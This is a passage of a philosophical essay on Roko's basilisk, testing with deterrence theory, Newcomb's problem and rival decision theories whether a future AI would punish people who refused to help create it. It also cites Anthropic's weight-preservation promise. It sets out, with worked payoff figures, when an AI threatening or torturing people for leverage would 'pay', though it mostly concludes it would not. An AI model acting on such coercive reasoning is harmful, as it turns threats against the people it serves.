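A future Anthropic model could come across this promise in its training data, along with evidence of whether the company has kept it. Some evidence already exists, and there may be more by then. Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made an exception for this model by keeping it available to paying users, and that it gets a weekly newsletter for its essays. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the original commitments went beyond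 anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Anthropic called preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step". The low cost makes the promise easier to believe, because someone reasoning by backward induction has less reason to expect Anthropic to break it. Anthropic's stated reasons concern users, research, safety and the welfare of the models, so this is not the kind of bargain Roko imagined. But the promise comes first and a model can learn about it later, which is the order that commitment requires.

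### Intentions that it would be wrong to carry out

A deposit makes punishing the better option after a refusal. An agent without a deposit might still resolve to punish refusers, and this might be wise if people could detect the resolution. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent should carry out the punishment if someone refuses anyway.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. The country also knows that it should not retaliate if attacked, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

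Kavka argued that it can be right for a country to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. But he thought such an intention would be hard to form, because rational and morally good people cannot sincerely intend to do something if they recognise conclusive reasons against it, however useful the intention would be. They might therefore have to corrupt themselves on purpose, for instance through re-education that would leave them caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Alternatively, they could hand control to someone who wants revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

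Kavka expected real cases of this kind to be rare. He noted that deterrence depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes, so bluffing will generally be promising. But when a bluff would fail, a sincere intention can have what he called *autonomous effects*, which do not depend on anyone carrying out the intention. The enemy's decision not to attack is one such effect. If people helped a future AI because they learned in time that it intended to punish, their help would be another.

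In a later paper, Kavka reduced the problem to a puzzle without war or innocent victims. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in their bank account before they have to choose. But once they have the money, they have no reason to drink the toxin. They know this tonight, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to drink it, and the billionaire is very good at detecting insincerity.

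### Gauthier's case for keeping to the plan

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks it is rational to form the intention, take the money and drink the toxin. He begins with two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart and who would both do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops will be ready first is about to retire to Florida and does not care about his neighbour, so once his own crops are in, he will have nothing to gain from returning the favour. If it is rational for him to choose whatever is best for him from then on, he will not return it. His neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone.

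Gauthier believes that something has gone wrong if rational people reliably do worse by their own standards. He judges a way of making decisions by its overall effect on a person's life, including the opportunities it creates. A farmer who keeps his word even when doing so no longer benefits him can give a sincere assurance, so he gets his neighbour's help. On Gauthier's view, this makes it rational for him to return the help later, although he could then do better by leaving for Florida instead.

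Gauthier thinks that people should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves them at least as well off as they would have been had they never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier adds that most people would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock on the vial, if that were the only way to get the money. Simply deciding to drink the toxin would be a more comfortable way to earn it.

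Many readers will still think it silly to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that Gauthier has not shown why drinking should be rational just because intending to drink was. Even if Gauthier is right about assurances, his test has a surprising result for threats.

His example is again about neighbours. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, since the other will need the lane anyway and can be expected to maintain it alone. The second farmer threatens to let the whole lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will have no usable lane. Had he never made the threat, he would have had to do all the work himself, but he would have had a lane, which he prefers. By Gauthier's test, the threat was foolish and it is not rational for him to carry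 it out. If he realises this in advance, he cannot sincerely make it either.

Assurances and threats differ because people have to honour an assurance after it has succeeded, but have to carry out a threat after it has failed. The farmer who helps with his neighbour's harvest has already had help with his own, while the farmer who ruins the lane has gained nothing to offset his loss. Gauthier acknowledged that this result was "personally somewhat embarrassing" because he had defended the rationality of deterrence more than once. Later in the article, he considers *policies*, which are more complex than single intentions. A policy of making many threats might do better than a single threat because the successes could outweigh the failures.

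### Lewis and Parfit on the rationality of following through

In his earlier defence of deterrence (1984), Gauthier was more favourable to carrying out threats. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, then the acts it requires are rational too. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agreed that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification, though his concern was whether threats are morally permissible.

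The philosopher David Lewis rejected this reasoning. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he accepted that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate, but denied that this makes it right to retaliate. "To form an intention today is one thing," he wrote. "To retaliate tomorrow is something else." It is consistent to approve of the intention and condemn the retaliation, because they are different acts with different effects. Lewis thought it was just unfortunate that doing the right thing today might cause someone to do the wrong thing tomorrow.

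Lewis also pointed out that the paradox disappears if retaliating would serve some purpose. For instance, someone who has staked their reputation on a threat may have a good reason to carry it out. Lewis doubted that nuclear deterrence was ever paradoxical in practice, since a commander whose country had just been attacked could not know that a counterattack would be useless. Destroying the enemy's remaining weapons might still protect something.

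A future AI might be unsure whether punishing someone would frighten other people, but it would know that the punishment could not make it exist any sooner. If it had no audience and no other use for the punishment, it would face a clearer case of the paradox than Lewis's commander. On Lewis's view, the AI should not punish, even if an earlier intention to punish would have been worth forming.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, explains why a policy can be good even if the acts it calls for are not. A deterrent policy is useful because of the intention or disposition behind it. If the policy succeeds, nobody has to retaliate, so retaliation cannot be necessary to its success. Even when a useful disposition does lead to harmful acts, Parfit says, those acts are only side effects. A person can have good reason to accept them as a consequence of having the disposition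 without having any reason to welcome them.

He illustrates this with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats no longer work and prepares to leave. While still insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it would be very odd to conclude that burning the manuscripts was rational too.

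Another of Parfit's cases challenges Gauthier's idea that people should stick to a disposition that was worth acquiring. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and carries out every threat he makes. To avoid becoming his slave, the other has trained himself to ignore all threats. One day the man with the bomb has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

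Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse the coconut and die. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been worth having overall, so even Gauthier's revised view implies that the man should refuse, although giving up one coconut would soon set him free. Parfit thinks refusing would be plainly irrational.

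Gauthier could avoid the conclusion by saying that people should act on a disposition only while it is in their interest to have it. But this would weaken his case for keeping promises. A disposition to keep promises is useful while someone is negotiating an agreement, but it may work against their interests afterwards if they could break the agreement without being caught.

### The need for an earlier moment

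Parfit's objections are strong, but even if they failed, the argument about a future AI would still face a problem. Gauthier argues that following a plan is rational because of what adopting it made possible. The farmer gives his assurance before his neighbour helps him, and the person with the toxin forms the intention before the billionaire pays. In both cases, the agent first takes on a commitment, and another person can then respond to it.

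The AI cannot commit itself to a threat before people decide whether to help create it, because it does not yet exist. Gauthier says that if none of an agent's past acts restricts its present choice, the agent should choose whatever it expects to be best from then on. The AI did nothing before the refusal that could restrict its choice, so it should leave the refuser alone.

Suppose the AI resolves on its first day to punish everyone who refused to help. It made this commitment before the punishment but after the refusals, so the commitment gained it no help with its creation. Keeping the commitment gives the AI −1 for each refuser, while never making it would have given 0. By Gauthier's test, the commitment is foolish and the AI should drop it.

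Bob, the program in LessWrong's story, is a harder case because his code exists before Alice decides whether to pay. If she reads it and pays, the policy in the code has benefited him. But someone else wrote the code, and Bob has not yet made any decision of his own. If Alice refuses, then when Bob runs he is in the same position as the farmer whose threat failed. For punishing her to be rational under Gauthier's theory, the policy would have to apply to other people too, and gain enough from them to make up for what Bob loses by punishing her.

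Defenders of Roko's argument could reply that the AI need not have adopted the policy earlier. It could work out which policy would have looked best before it knew anything about its situation, and follow that policy now. This is roughly how agents should choose under updateless decision theory, another unorthodox theory from LessWrong.

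## Whether punishing can matter to the past without causing it

An AI that chose its policy this way might punish a refuser while knowing that the punishment could not cause anyone to have helped. This reply does not dispute the causal diagram, so it is harder to answer than Roko's suggestion about precommitment. It relies on what writers on the subject call an *acausal* connection, in which the supposed influence runs through correlation or shared reasoning rather than through causes. In a few cases, this idea is surprisingly difficult to reject.

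### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A contestant faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, or she can take both. A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already predicted her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

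If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. These are *conditional* expectations, each calculated by assuming she has made that choice. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

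But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full. If her choice cannot change *q*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so she gains $1,000 by taking both, whatever *q* is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise her to take both whether it was full or empty.

People who take one box point out that they nearly always leave as millionaires. People who take both boxes reply that the predictor has just decided to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that a problem can reward a bad theory, as when a predictor gives money to anyone whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first option. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds to what people choose, not to how they reach the choice, so anyone can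 get the million by predictably taking one box.

Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a 2020 survey in which about 40% of them favoured taking both boxes and about 31% favoured taking one. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the problem or held another view.

In an argument like Roko's, the future AI would be in the contestant's position, the person deciding whether to help would be the predictor, and their help would be the million. Punishing a refuser leaves the AI worse off by 1, just as leaving the transparent box behind leaves the contestant worse off by $1,000. If the person helps only when they predict that the AI would punish a refusal, then an AI that would punish tends to get the help, seemingly for the same reason that people who take one box tend to get the million.

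### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Many people who would take both boxes reason differently about another problem. Two agents in separate rooms must each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other agent does, yet both do far better if both cooperate than if both defect.

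Now suppose the agents are two copies of one computer program in separate rooms, and each cares only about its own winnings. The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and both copies receive the same input. If one copy prints "walnut", the other does too. In practice, a copy that wants a word to appear in the other room can get it there by printing it in its own, even if the rooms are too far apart for a signal to arrive in time.

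Some philosophers regard this as a real form of control. The copies cannot choose differently, so only two of the four outcomes can happen. A program that holds its copy's choice fixed while comparing its own options therefore includes outcomes that cannot happen. If it assigns a 99% probability to its copy defecting, it calculates the value of cooperating as 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, although a program that cooperates is certain to get the full $1,000,000.

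One objection is that the copies' outputs match simply because the same code causes both, and neither output causes the other. Defenders of acausal control can accept this. They point out that the code also determines the program's own output, but this doesn't make it pointless for the program to work out what to do. If a program can decide its own output even though its code has already settled it, then it is not much stranger to say that it also decides what the same code prints elsewhere.

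This argument seems convincing for exact copies, or at least it is hard to see what a program would gain by defecting. The argument weakens as the agents become less alike. Even two copies might choose differently if one were told that the other had already chosen, because their inputs would then differ. A future AI and a frightened donor in 2010 would have very little in common, and the AI would have a record of the donor's choice that the donor never saw. Any connection between their choices would have to come from the donor's ability to predict the AI, as in Newcomb's problem, rather than from their similarity.

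### Four decision theories

The main decision theories differ in what they let an agent infer from its own choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* compares them by drawing Newcomb's problem as a mechanised diagram, in which the contestant's policy has its own node with an arrow to her act. Another path runs from the policy to the prediction, because a reliable predictor bases predictions on what sort of chooser each contestant is. The act and the prediction have arrows to her utility, since together they determine how much money she gets.

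Let *D* be the act, *R* the policy, *O* what the agent has observed and *U* its utility. The expression do(*D* = *d*) means an intervention that sets the act to *d*.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, which is the act *d* with the highest value of

E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *O* = *o*].

The intervention removes the arrow from policy to act. The act is then no longer evidence about the policy, and so not about the prediction either. So the contestant takes both boxes, and the program defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

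*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news, given what it already knows:

E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *O* = *o*].

The agent treats its act as a fact it has just learned, not as an intervention, and updates its other beliefs accordingly. If the contestant takes one box, this is evidence that her policy is to take one box, and therefore that the predictor filled that box. So she takes one box, and for the same reason the program cooperates with its copy.

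EDT has trouble with other correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to a smoker, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual account, EDT tells people not to smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. This advice seems foolish, since giving up smoking doesn't change whether someone has the lesion.

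*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to take one box and smoke as well. An agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or accurately modelled. The predictor has a model of the contestant's reasoning, so the prediction depends on what that reasoning concludes. A lesion doesn't model anyone, and FDT therefore treats the link between smoking and cancer as a mere correlation. In the notation of the diagram, the agent chooses the policy *r* with the highest value of

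E[*U* | do(*R* = *r*)].

The intervention is on the policy, so it affects both the act and the prediction. The formula also leaves out *O*, so the agent evaluates its policies without taking into account what it has observed.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is called updateless because the agent picks the best policy before taking any observation into account, and then follows it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but that they seem to rely on the same kind of dependence. In Yudkowsky and Soares's original version of FDT, the agent chooses only its output for its current observation, not a whole policy. This difference is small enough to ignore for the future AI, where the only output in question is what it does about a refusal.

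### An AI with a record of the refusal

Suppose the future AI has a completely reliable record that a certain person refused to help. If it follows causal decision theory (CDT), it leaves the person alone, because punishing would only lower its payoff by 1.

EDT, the theory most often associated with "managing the news", leads to the same answer. The AI already knows for certain that the person refused, so nothing it does can be further evidence about that. Without this knowledge, punishing might have been evidence that the person helped, just as taking one box is evidence of a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. In the diagram, conditioning on the record blocks the path that runs back from the AI's act through its policy to the person's choice. The same thing happens if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. A contestant who can see the million learns nothing about it from her own choice,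 so under EDT she should take both boxes.

If the record is unreliable, EDT may recommend punishment. Suppose a fire has damaged the archive, and the AI's best guess is that this person refused. Punishing them would suggest that it is a severe AI, and someone who had foreseen a severe AI would have been more likely to help. Suppose the chance that the person helped is 40% if the AI punishes them and 20% if it does not. Punishing then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3, and not punishing has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. The AI therefore punishes the person because doing so is evidence that its record is wrong and that they did nothing to deserve punishment.

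This requires quite a strong correlation. Punishing always lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and help raises it by 10, so punishing must raise the probability that the person helped by more than 10 percentage points. The AI may also know too much about itself to learn anything from punishing. In the smoking case, someone who notices a craving already has evidence of the lesion, and learns nothing more about it by lighting a cigarette. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence* of EDT, after the urge the smoker feels. An AI that had read its own code would already know how severe it was, so punishing might give it no new evidence about what people had foreseen.

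FDT and UDT can recommend punishing a person even when the record is certain, because they compare policies as if the AI had not yet seen the record. Suppose the person predicts the AI's policy with 99% accuracy, and helps only if they predict that it punishes refusers. The policy of punishing refusers is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1) = 9.89 to the AI, while the policy of sparing everyone is worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1. Punishing refusers is therefore much better, and if the AI then finds that this person predicted wrongly and refused, it follows the policy and punishes them.

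The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why anyone would accept this. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if it predicts that the contestant, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 in the first box behind. Contestants who follow CDT or EDT would take both boxes, so they usually find the second one empty and win $11,000 on average. A contestant whose policy is to take only the million when she sees it, and the $1,000 when she doesn't, wins $990,010 on average. Anyone who could bind themselves to this policy in advance would want to. A contestant who follows FDT or UDT acts on it without having bound herself.

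Critics object that an agent that can see exactly what each option will give it should not choose the smaller amount. The contestant could at least reply that she is looking at a million dollars. The AI's policy has gained it nothing comparable from this particular refuser, and it would be using resources to hurt someone because of help that other people, or the same person under other circumstances, might have given.

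Even an AI that follows FDT or UDT has reason to punish only if the person's choice depends on the AI's policy. Let *a* be the probability that the person helps if the policy is to punish refusers, and *b* the probability that they help if the policy is to spare everyone. Punishing has an expected value of 10*a* − (1 − *a*), and sparing has an expected value of 10*b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, then however frightened the person is, punishing is worse by 1 − *a*, the expected loss from punishing refusers.

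For FDT, the person's forecast must *track* the policy, meaning that the forecast would have been different if the policy had been different. A correlation produced by a common cause is not enough. For example, a society that admires harsh punishment might produce both nervous donors and programmers who build vengeful machines. Fear and vengeance would then be correlated, as smoking and cancer are in the imaginary world, even though the donors had not modelled the machine's reasoning.

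A benevolent AI would have another reason not to punish. The calculation above counts each punishment as a loss of only 1, but torturing a human being should count for a lot more. If the AI counted it as a loss of 1,000, the policy of punishing refusers would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, even with a person who predicts the AI with 99% accuracy. That is less than the 0.1 it would get by sparing everyone.

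UDT also leaves open how much the AI should disregard, and its supporters have not agreed on how to decide. If the AI ignores only its record of this person, it still knows that it exists, and therefore that enough people helped. If it also ignores its own existence, it has to consider whether a policy of torture would have stopped people from building it at all. The commenter who warned Roko about a mob with pitchforks thought it would. In that case *a* is lower than *b*, and the AI gets less help if it adopts the policy of punishing, in addition to what it loses by carrying out the punishments.

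### Physical and logical causes

In Newcomb's problem, the contestant is alive when the predictor studies her. Her policy, or whatever in her brain amounts to one, exists before the prediction and can cause it in the ordinary way. A future AI's policy does not exist when people decide whether to help, so it cannot cause their forecasts. The arrow from policy to forecast must therefore represent something other than ordinary causation.

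*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses the example of the two copies to explain what intervening on a program's policy might mean. A physical intervention changes what one computer does with the code and leaves the other copy alone. A *logical* intervention supposes that the same code produces a different policy wherever it runs, so it changes both copies. FDT uses logical interventions, which is why it cooperates with the copy.

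The distinction matters for *updateless CDT*, a version of CDT that chooses policies instead of acts and ignores its observations. Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the contestant's policy physically causes the prediction. But it defects against the copy because its own policy doesn't physically cause the copy's policy. It would also have no reason to punish people who refused before the AI's policy existed.

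| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Exact copy | AI with a certain record of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Takes both | Defects | Does not punish |
| EDT | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates | Does not punish |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Takes one | Defects | Does not punish, unless its policy existed first and the person could learn of it |
| FDT and UDT | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates | May punish, if the person's forecast tracked its policy |

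Bob, the program in LessWrong's story, is an exception of the kind mentioned in the table because Alice reads its code before she decides whether to pay, whereas Roko's donors had no code to read.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6,288 to 1,048, both display 7,336. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different correct answer while the other's answer stays the same. The comparison depends on both machines doing the same sum. A man who writes 7,336 because it is the end of his sister's phone number also has the right answer, but he would have written it whatever the sum came to. A donor who imagines a vengeful AI might be following the same reasoning as the AI, like the calculators doing the same sum, or might have imagined it for reasons unrelated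 to what the AI would decide, like the man with the phone number.

Judging which of these a donor resembles would require a theory that does not yet exist. An EDT agent can learn what it needs to know by observing what usually happens to agents who make each choice. For CDT, someone could run an experiment that assigns choices at random, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that nobody can say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. People can often picture what would happen if every instance of some code behaved differently, but they have no procedure for measuring it. FDT would need a formal theory of logical causality, or something like one.

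The same paper suggests an updateless form of EDT as a probable substitute, since it relies only on correlations between policies and outcomes. This would be of limited use to the first superintelligence, which would have no earlier cases for comparing how often people helped AIs that punish with how often they helped AIs that don't.

### An AI that redesigns itself

A future AI might adopt FDT only after noticing that agents who follow CDT miss out on a lot of money. An agent that follows CDT can have good reason to change itself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering such an agent two binding commitments, one to take only one box, which takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, but would refuse the second, because it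 does nothing to protect her from cancer.

The first offer depends on timing. Suppose an AI that follows CDT can redesign itself on Monday and knows that it will play Newcomb's game twice later in the week. The predictor in one game examined the AI on Sunday and has already either filled the box or left it empty. The predictor in the other game will examine the AI on Tuesday. Both predictors are right 99% of the time.

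On Monday, the AI considers what each possible redesign would cause. If it becomes an agent that takes one box in the game with Tuesday's predictor, that predictor will probably notice and fill the box, so the AI's expected winnings in that game rise from $11,000 to $990,000. Also taking one box in the game with Sunday's predictor would lose it $1,000 and gain it nothing, because nothing it does on Monday can change what Sunday's predictor put in the box. So it redesigns itself to take one box in the game with Tuesday's predictor and both boxes in the game with Sunday's. It would do this even if it thought Sunday's predictor had foreseen the redesign.

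People who refused to help build the AI are like Sunday's predictor, because they formed any expectations before the AI existed to redesign itself. An AI that began with CDT could therefore have reason to turn itself into one that punishes people who refuse *later* requests, if those people might find out about the change. It would have no reason to include anyone who refused earlier. An AI that began with EDT would also have little reason to include them, at least if it already had reliable records, because redesigning itself could not give it favorable evidence about refusals it already knew of.

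It seems odd for an agent to treat two equally good predictors differently because of when they did their work. Supporters of FDT regard this as a sign that CDT is wrong from the beginning, and they may be right. But an argument that the AI *will* punish people needs more than the claim that FDT is the better theory. An agent that cares only about what its choices cause cannot reason its way to a theory like FDT by itself, so either somebody would have to build the AI with such a theory, or the AI would have to acquire one for some reason other than the expected effects of the change.

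### Treating a sign as a means

People often act as though they could influence something by producing a sign of it. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The students thought the research was about the psychology and medicine of athletics. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the researchers misled them into thinking that how long they could keep an arm in the water was a sign of how healthy they were.

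The students could not improve their health by how they behaved in the test, but they still chose actions that led to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, according to Arad's summary in a paper on magical thinking. This is like transplanting healthy turf to make it true that the sprinkler was on. If someone keeps an arm in the water *because* it would be a good sign, doing so becomes much weaker evidence of good health.

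Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people manage this by treating their own deliberate action as if they had merely observed it. They expected this to be easier when the situation is vague enough to allow either description, and tested the idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots. In terms of the causal diagrams, a self-deceiver sets a variable and then draws conclusions as though they had only observed its value.

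An AI that punished refusers in order to have been helped would resemble the students, but the comparison is imperfect because a heart does not predict what its owner will do in a cold-water test. In that respect the heart is like the lesion, and FDT would not recommend keeping an arm in the water for the heart's sake. Quattrone and Tversky's result is therefore evidence that people confuse signs of an outcome with means of producing it, but it does not show whether taking one box in Newcomb's problem involves the same confusion.

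Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, many people competed when they knew the other player's move, whether it was to compete or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This is strange, because they would have wanted to compete whichever move they learned of. An AI with a record of someone's refusal is like a player who knows the other's move, and players in that position looked after their own payoff.

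In a test of Newcomb's problem, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from an existing database. They wanted to rule out the idea that the choice could retroactively change the prediction. Even so, 65% took one box and 35% took both. Shafir and Tversky called this *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if their choice could influence the outcome without believing that it can.

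Later experiments suggest that people's choices depend heavily on how the problem is worded. In the first study in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 84.8% of 99 people turned down a visible $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, 66.3% of 92 people accepted it. The second version explained that the predicting machine used information it had collected beforehand. It also asked participants what they would receive in all four possible outcomes, while the first asked only about the two in which the machine was right.

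The two studies recruited people through different websites. Both excluded more than two-thirds of their recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The paper favors the explanation that asking about all four outcomes made people notice that the money was either already there or not. It also suggests that when two things are very strongly correlated, people tend to act as though one causes the other, even if they would not say that it does.

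Arguments about a future AI might benefit from the same effect. They usually involve an AI that punishes and people who help because of it. They seldom include an AI that gets help from frightened people but isn't dangerous, or one that tortures people who were never going to help it.

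## How well a person would have to predict the future AI

Even an AI that followed updateless decision theory (UDT) would have no reason to punish refusers unless people's forecasts tracked its policy. How closely they must track it depends partly on how often frightened people give in.

### When a policy of punishing would pay

A short calculation shows roughly how accurate the forecasts would have to be. Let *B* be the value to the AI of one person's help, and *c* the value it loses by punishing one person. Let *s* be the chance that a person forecasts punishment if the AI's policy is to punish refusers (the forecast's sensitivity), and *f* the chance that they forecast it if the AI's policy is never to punish (the false-alarm rate). Let *r* be the chance that someone who forecasts punishment responds by helping. For simplicity, assume that only people who forecast punishment help.

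If the policy is to punish, a person helps with probability *rs* and otherwise refuses, so the policy is worth *rsB* − (1 − *rs*)*c*. If the policy is never to punish, the AI still gets help from people who fear it by mistake, which is worth *rfB*. The gain from punishing is the difference between the two:

*r*(*s* − *f*)*B* − (1 − *rs*)*c*.

The first part is the additional help that a punishing AI receives. The second is what it spends on people who refuse anyway. With the payoffs from the earlier examples, where *B* is 10 and *c* is 1, the result can go either way. The other numbers here are invented:

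| Situation | *s* | *f* | *r* | Gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear has no connection with the policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Forecasts track the policy a little, and everyone who is afraid helps | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | +1.6 |
| Forecasts track the policy a little, and one frightened person in five helps | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.48 |

Where fear has no connection with the policy, the AI gets no additional help and pays to punish the half who refuse.

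The result of +1.6 counts in favour of Roko's argument, even though the people in that example are right only six times in ten, whichever policy the AI has. Someone tossing a coin would be right five times in ten. If everyone who is afraid helps, then with these payoffs an accuracy of just over 52% is enough to make punishing worthwhile. The objection that nobody could predict a superintelligence perfectly is therefore weak, because the argument doesn't require perfect prediction.

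Forecasts must be much more accurate if frightened people often refuse to help, and they may have good reasons to refuse even if they believe the threat. If one in five of them helps, the forecasts must be right more than 71% of the time, and if one in ten helps, more than 95%. If fewer than one in eleven helps, punishing is a losing policy even when everyone forecasts the AI perfectly.

In the example with a gain of 1.6, punishing stops being worthwhile once the AI loses more than 5 per punishment, which is half the value of one person's help. A benevolent AI would surely lose more than that by torturing someone.

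### Forecasts that are right by luck

The condition depends on *s* − *f*, and a person can be right about the AI while this difference is zero. For example, a woman who expects every advanced AI to be vindictive will be right if the AI is vindictive, but she would have predicted the same of a gentle one, so her *s* and *f* are both 1.

Some people would predict the AI better than others. Suppose one person in a hundred can tell exactly what the AI will do, and the other 99 expect punishment half the time, whatever the AI is like. If everyone who expects punishment helps, the AI loses about 0.4 per person under a policy of punishing everyone who refuses. Under a policy of punishing only the well-informed person for refusing, it gains 10 and never has to punish anyone, because that person helps.

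So Roko's idea that the AI would single out people who had thought carefully about it made some sense. By the same logic, an AI that could distinguish these people from those who had only read a frightening summary of the argument and worried about it would have no reason to punish the second group.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In his 2014 comments on Reddit, Yudkowsky admitted that the causal objection was less decisive than it looked. Anyone who accepts a theory that lets agents cooperate with their copies may also have to accept that an agent could carry out a threat for similar reasons. He therefore added two objections that apply even if such a theory is correct.

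Under the decision theory Yudkowsky had proposed, two agents in a prisoner's dilemma have to know a good deal about each other before they can count on cooperation, even when both want it. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to expose themselves to blackmail by a future AI, even if they tried. In the calculation, his claim means that *s* and *f* are practically equal for everyone alive.

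He did not prove this, but people's estimates of the danger suggest that he was right. Roko put the probability at one in 500, whereas a commenter in a later LessWrong discussion guessed that the chance of an AI resurrecting and torturing him was closer to one in ten billion. They may have had slightly different events in mind, but their estimates differ by a factor of 20 million. The future AI's policy is the same in both cases, whatever it is, so the difference must come from the people and what they had read or assumed.

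Yudkowsky's other objection is that the AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than carry it out. He compared it to a player in a prisoner's dilemma who persuades the other player to cooperate and then defects. Suppose 90% of people expect punishment and help, whatever the AI's policy is. The AI's payoff is then 9 if it never punishes anyone and 8.9 if it punishes the remaining 10%.

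This objection is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on the one about knowledge. A bluff works only on people who cannot tell that it is a bluff. Against someone who could read the AI's policy exactly, bluffing would be worth nothing to the AI, while punishing would be worth 10. The word "bluff" is also slightly misleading, because the future AI would just leave people alone and keep whatever it had already gained from their fear.

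Yudkowsky also asked why anyone would bother to learn so much about a blackmailer when that would give it a reason to act. He said he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. That may have been prudent, but people should not accept an objection they cannot examine.

### A superintelligence that understands people perfectly

People who find the argument frightening often reply that a superintelligence could easily get the required knowledge by simulating everyone who had ever heard of it and working out what each of them thought and why.

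If the AI could simulate people perfectly, it would know *s*, *f* and *r* for each person, but knowing these numbers would not change them. If a man in 2010 was going to be afraid whatever the AI was like, a perfect simulation of him would be too. The AI would learn that *s* and *f* were equal for him, and so that a policy of punishing him was a waste. Better knowledge of people would therefore make the AI less likely to punish them by mistake.

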